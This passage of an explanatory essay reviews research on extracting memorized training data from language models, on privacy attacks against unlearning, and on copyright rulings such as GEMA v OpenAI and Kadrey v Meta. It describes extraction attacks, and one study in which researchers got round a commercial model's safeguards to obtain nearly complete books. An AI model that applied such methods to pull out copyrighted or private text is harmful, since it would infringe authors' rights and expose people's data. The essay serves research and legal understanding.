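A successful extraction does not always prove that removal failed, either, since a model can sometimes reconstruct material it was not trained on. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still generate images of him, because he appears in some of the personal photographs it was trained on. To prevent this, someone would have to decide in advance which other data to remove.

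### When deletion exposes data

Removing one person's data can make another person's easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, which cites both of Erlingsson's papers. They trained 200,000 small image classifiers and used membership inference to find which of 50,000 pictures an attacker could most easily identify as training data. When the attack was set to wrongly flag one picture in 10,000, it correctly identified 1.5 per cent of the training pictures. Without the 5,000 most vulnerable pictures, the figure should have been 0.1 per cent.

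When the researchers removed those 5,000 and retrained, the attack still identified 0.6 per cent of the rest. Pictures that had been safe among more unusual ones became identifiable. Removing random pictures had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. A company that refuses a deletion request because its tests detect nothing could find that the same data becomes detectable after it grants other people's requests. But the experiment tested only whether images could be identified as training data, and it is not evidence that deletion makes text easier to extract.

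In a more recent study that does concern text, *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2, on three standard test collections. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original models without a tenth of the texts, which is exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data. They assumed that an attacker had the first half of each deleted text, and counted how often the attacker could recover the second half word for word using the model fine-tuned on all the texts, the one fine-tuned without the deleted texts, or a comparison of the two.

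| Collection and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The researchers could extract almost nothing from the new model alone, so the unlearning worked as Bourtoule and colleagues defined it. But the difference between the two models indicated what had been removed, and by using both, they recovered more of the text than they could from the old model alone. The gain was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and they could already extract more from it.

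The attack requires half of the text and either the old model or a saved record of its probabilities. That is a lot to assume for a commercial chatbot, but it is realistic for models with downloadable weights, since many people keep earlier versions and the developer cannot recall them. The experiments removed a tenth of a fine-tuning set, and the effect may be much weaker when a company removes one person's data from a web-sized training set. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), which also tested an attack on SISA with five shards, suggests that combining several models reduces the influence of any single record.

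### What OpenAI told the Munich court

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a copyright judgment by LG München I about song lyrics, records OpenAI's arguments about unlearning. OpenAI said that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data, because training cannot be undone, and that "unlearning" a particular piece of content was not possible at the current state of research (paragraph 84). It also said that it repeatedly adjusts the weights after training so that its models do not produce unwanted content (paragraph 83).

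A party made this argument in its own defence, in a case that did not concern the GDPR. The argument is too strong if it means that no method exists, because a company can always retrain without the data. As a claim about removing one text from a large trained model, it agrees with Bogen and colleagues, who say there is no way to locate and cleanly delete a training example in the weights. The methods that appeared to work were used on much smaller models, and the evidence for them was that tests no longer found the text.

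If Article 17 applies to weights, a company in OpenAI's position would have to retrain the model, withdraw it or persuade a regulator that suppressing the output is enough. The article has no general exception for technically difficult deletion. OpenAI also told the court that its models store no training data. Under that view, and under Hamburg's, the weights contain nothing to erase. But Hamburg still expects companies to honour erasure requests for a system's output, and OpenAI pleaded that it cannot fully control the output either.

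## Verbatim reproduction in copyright disputes

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so a lawsuit over a language model has to identify a copy. Developers copy texts to assemble training data, the trained weights may contain a copy of any text the model has memorized, and a copy may appear in the model's output. In the EU, the text and data mining exception permits some copying for automated analysis. In the US, the main question is usually fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original.

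### The source of "de minimis"

The "de minimis" prediction that the GPT-2 study tested comes from EFF's *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). Kit Walsh wrote it in answer to questions from the US patent office, including whether existing law could deal with an AI process that creates an infringing work. Walsh replied that if someone produces a work with a tool trained on many others, the copying from each is "likely to be" trivial. The prediction is therefore about what usually happens in a tool's outputs.

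Carlini and colleagues presented the phrase as "prevailing wisdom" and paired it with the belief that models do not significantly memorize any particular training example. They also cited the comment for the view that extraction attacks are unlikely to work in practice, though it never discusses such attacks. Their results show exceptions to Walsh's prediction, but not that it is usually wrong.

The study is a bigger problem for EFF's claim, elsewhere in the comment, that the statistical relationships that make up a model are "a purely factual analysis" of its training data and unlikely to include creative elements that copyright protects. That claim is hard to defend for a model that can reproduce long passages after a short prompt.

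Four of Erlingsson's co-authors on the GPT-2 paper discussed copyright more directly in a blog post, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). They gave GPT-3, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2, the beginning of the third chapter of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and it continued the text correctly for about 240 words. GPT-2 reproduced 264 lines of code from Bitcoin software with six small mistakes. Given the first two lines of a computer game's configuration file, it produced the other 1,446 almost perfectly.

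They compared these results with OpenAI's own submission to the patent office, which said that well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate, in any nontrivial portion, unaltered data" from a particular work. They thought the results weakened the case for fair use but did not settle it, because that case does not rest only on the absence of memorization. They also thought the use of the output might matter, and that a page of *Harry Potter* in a creative-writing tool would be a clearer infringement than the same page appearing by accident in a translation.

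In a note also titled *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*, Willison compared the *Harry Potter* example with the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the newspaper presented memorized articles that GPT-4 had produced.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

The most detailed ruling on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work is *GEMA v OpenAI*, which the Munich regional court LG München I decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The case concerned two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

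In paragraph 169 the court cites the GPT-2 study, naming Erlingsson among its authors, for the general point that models can contain training data and that people can extract it. It cites two other works alongside it, a 2024 study of code models and "The Files are in the Computer", a 2025 article by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. None of these works could show that GPT-4 had memorized "Atemlos", and the court relied on other evidence for that.

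Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or the first verse. Its answers contained recognisable lyrics, and it had not searched the web for them. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked the answers by testing its prompts repeatedly and setting up custom versions of the chatbot to act as an expert on song lyrics. Such a role may make a model more likely to recite lyrics, but it doesn't supply any of them. OpenAI also submitted a prompt with thirteen small puzzles, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper, to show that a user can steer a model to any text. The answers, joined together, made lines from two of the songs. The court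 thought this helped GEMA because it showed how much steering a model needs when the user supplies the words. Carlini and colleagues had used short prompts for the same reason.

For five of the nine songs, the outputs contained most of the lyrics. For the other four, the court relied on shorter passages surrounded by invented text, such as 15 words of "Männer" and the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad". Nasr and colleagues, who required a match of at least 50 tokens, would not have counted 15 words as memorized. But they were searching for matches anywhere in a huge collection of text, where short coincidences are common. Here the words matched the specific song the prompt asked about, so coincidence is still very unlikely.

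It is less clear that these outputs support the court's statement, in paragraph 203, that the lyrics had gone into the parameters completely. GEMA attributed the errors to randomness in choosing each word and said the model itself contained the full text. OpenAI called almost all the outputs hallucinations. Measuring the probability that the model gives to each word of the real lyrics would test the court's statement better than reading the model's answers. The court mentioned such methods but considered a comparison of the texts sufficient. Whether the parameters contained all or only part of the lyrics made little practical difference, because the injunction covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

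### From memorization to a copy

OpenAI also argued that in research, "memorization" means only that a model can produce content identical to its training data in response to certain inputs (paragraph 82), which would make it another name for regurgitation. That is close to the definition in the GPT-2 paper, which refers only to what someone can extract. The Munich court instead defined memorization as the presence of the training data in the parameters. The paper it cites does not use that definition, but the random strings recovered from GPT-2 do support inferring what a model's weights contain from its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann explicitly treat memorization as a fact about the model and regurgitation as a fact about its output.

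The court then had to decide whether memorized lyrics legally count as a reproduction. EU law defines reproduction broadly, covering direct or indirect, temporary or permanent copies "by any means and in any form". German courts ask whether the work is physically fixed in a form that people can perceive, directly or with technical help.

On fixation, OpenAI argued that nobody could point to a set of data in the model that embodied a particular song. It said that each parameter reflects the whole training set, and that the probability of a sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. The court compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. Storing music as an MP3 is a reproduction even though the format discards much of the original sound, and a progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file. On this reasoning, losing or scattering information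 does not prevent something from being a copy. The court left open how memorization works in detail and found it enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

It was then easy to establish that the work could be perceived, since a user needed only the chatbot, a screen and a simple question. The court added that there can still be a copy even if perceiving the work requires special knowledge or full access to the parameters.

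The court acknowledges that German copyright lawyers dispute both steps. It rejects an argument from an article by Leistner and Antoine that a copy must be something one can specifically delimit, and notes that Raue, in a leading commentary, disagrees about copies that only someone with special knowledge could perceive. The MP3 comparison also has a weakness, because any player turns an MP3 into the same recording every time, whereas a model's answer depends on the prompt and partly on chance. GEMA had submitted further outputs for all nine songs, which the court considered repeatable enough. But a test based on what a model can generate needs some limit on the prompt, since otherwise OpenAI's thirteen puzzles would also prove a copy. The court supplied that limit by treating simple prompts as a matter of proof.

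The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had used the same GPT-2 study a year earlier to argue that language models store no personal data. The two positions rest on different legal terms, personal data and reproduction, but they also reflect opposite views of what the weights contain.

### Why the data mining exception failed

The German version of the exception, section 44b of the Copyright Act, implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. It permits the copies needed for this analysis, unless the rightholder has reserved the use. OpenAI argued that lawmakers had intended the exception to cover AI training, and that it must therefore cover any copies that training leaves in the model.

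The court accepted the first half of this argument, that copies made to assemble a training set can fall under the exception, and GEMA had not sued over those copies. But the directive covers only copies made for text and data mining, and a copy that remains in the finished model is not used for further analysis. OpenAI's statement that its models were not designed to reproduce training data counted against it here. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. The law gives authors no payment for mining because analysis does not affect their ability to exploit their works, but a model that can reproduce those works does affect it.

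The court's reasoning applies to more than song lyrics. It said in paragraph 209 that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. A developer usually cannot know before training which works its model will memorize, so it would be hard to tell in advance whether training was lawful. The court accepted this uncertainty because, in its view, developers create the risk and authors should not have to bear it.

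### What OpenAI knew

The GPT-2 study was more directly relevant to a second question, whether OpenAI had been at fault. Under German law, an infringer who acted without intent or negligence can sometimes pay compensation to avoid an injunction. The court refused OpenAI this option, finding in paragraph 232 that the company had known about memorization in its models since Carlini and colleagues published the study at a security conference in 2021. OpenAI had confirmed to the researchers that the passages were in GPT-2's training data. The court also noted that one of the authors worked at OpenAI, though the paper lists two who did. It also cited the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which the researchers had reported to OpenAI before publishing it.

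This is a stronger use of the paper than the one in paragraph 169. A study of GPT-2 provides little evidence about which lyrics a later model contains, but it is good evidence that that model's developer had been warned.

The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the outputs because the prompts had been simple. It dismissed a separate claim that false versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, saying it needed about that long to train a new model. The court refused because more than a year had passed since GEMA's warning letter.

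### Rare strings and famous works

The GPT-2 study concentrated on text found in very few documents, whereas the lyrics of a hit song may appear on thousands of web pages. In one way this makes the study more persuasive for GEMA, because if a model can memorize a string from a single document, it is no surprise that it can memorize "Atemlos". But the study's count of 604 passages can't be used to estimate how many songs or novels a model contains, because the researchers weren't looking for them.

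In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) argues that lawyers can conclude from his papers only that models sometimes output their training data. He and his co-authors look for private details, while copyright protects creative expression, and much of what they extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate. They also design their attacks to find the worst case, and they report minimum figures. He advises lawyers to test the model in dispute.

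Carlini's examples involve later papers without Erlingsson, and they show lawyers on both sides overreaching. Lawyers argued in one filing that researchers had generated 175 million images and found only 109 copies or near-copies of training images. But the researchers had tested 350,000 training images, with 500 attempts for each, so Carlini considers 350,000 the right comparison. In a case about GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, the plaintiffs relied on a study showing that larger models memorize more. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' own code. In another case, the image company DeviantArt argued that the 109 images proved that copying of the plaintiffs' works was implausible, but the judge declined to dismiss the claims on that basis.

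Researchers have since tested models on books, the kind of work at issue in copyright cases. The Understanding AI article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* describes a 2025 study by Cooper, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and others. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. For 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly, which is different from reciting 42 per cent of the book in one go. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Lemley told Understanding AI that the team had expected one or two per cent, and that the variation was the first surprise.

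In a 2026 study of commercial models, *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues asked each model to continue the opening of a book and then to keep going. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some books almost in full, but only after the researchers used a technique to get round its safeguards. GPT-4.1 gave about 4 per cent before refusing to continue. All four models are now old, but the results contradict any general claim that safeguards on commercial products prevent extraction.

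The difference between famous and obscure books makes it hard to generalise from one author's case to another's. It also limits technical remedies. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that differential privacy does not stop a model from memorising a work that appears in thousands of records.

### Getty and Kadrey

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge held that it was not, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Getty had already dropped its claims about outputs, as well as its claims about training, which it dropped because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

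The two courts differ on how to describe a model's weights, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show specific lyrics coming out of the model. Getty had cited the 2023 image study in a filing against Stability AI, but according to Carlini that study found no Getty images among those it extracted. It did find that the name Ann Graham Lotz was enough to make Stable Diffusion produce a training photograph of her, and Carlini sees no explanation except that the model had stored it. A court can correctly find that a model contains none of one company's pictures even if it contains a few of someone else's.

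In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided in California in June 2025, the novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other writers sued over the training of Llama. The judge assessed regurgitation by what the model could output. Even with prompts designed to extract text, the writers' expert could not get more than 50 words from any of their books, so the outputs did not substitute for the originals. The judge ruled that Meta's use was fair on the evidence before him, but suggested that authors might win by proving that large numbers of AI-written books harmed the market for theirs, which would not require proof of memorization.

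The US Copyright Office came closer to the Munich view in a May 2025 report. The Office considered that a model's weights could infringe the reproduction right if the model had memorized substantial protected expression.

### The second Munich judgment

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including by storing them "in the form of parameters" in a model on German servers. The court also prohibited copying the songs in the United States for training, although Suno had pleaded fair use and relied on *Kadrey*.

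The prompts were more complex than in the OpenAI case. GEMA entered each song's complete lyrics, title and style, and Suno's generator returned music resembling the original. GEMA made 338 attempts, 176 of them for "Atemlos", and chose the most striking result for each song. Suno argued that the words had dictated the rhythm and much of the melody. The prompts contained no notes, so they cannot fully explain a matching tune. But lyrics constrain the music written for them, and choosing the best of many attempts makes a chance resemblance more likely.

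Suno also said that its parameters could not store even 1 per cent of its training data. A model with that limit could still store six songs, just as the shrunken news model in "The Secret Sharer" retained its canary.

GEMA again relied on the research, pleading that Suno had known about memorization, or at least should have known, since a 2021 study by "Carlini et al.", apparently the GPT-2 paper. Suno denied knowing of any memorization in its model. The argument is weaker against Suno than against OpenAI, because the researchers tested OpenAI's own model and studied text, not music.

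Higher courts may still reject the reasoning in the first case. The Bavarian state's legal database lists an appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e), with no date for a decision. GEMA had asked the regional court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, but the regional court ruled without doing so. A Hungarian court has sent the Court of Justice related questions in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a case about a chatbot's use of press articles. It asked whether training such a system involves reproduction and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception covers it. The answers would also bind German courts.
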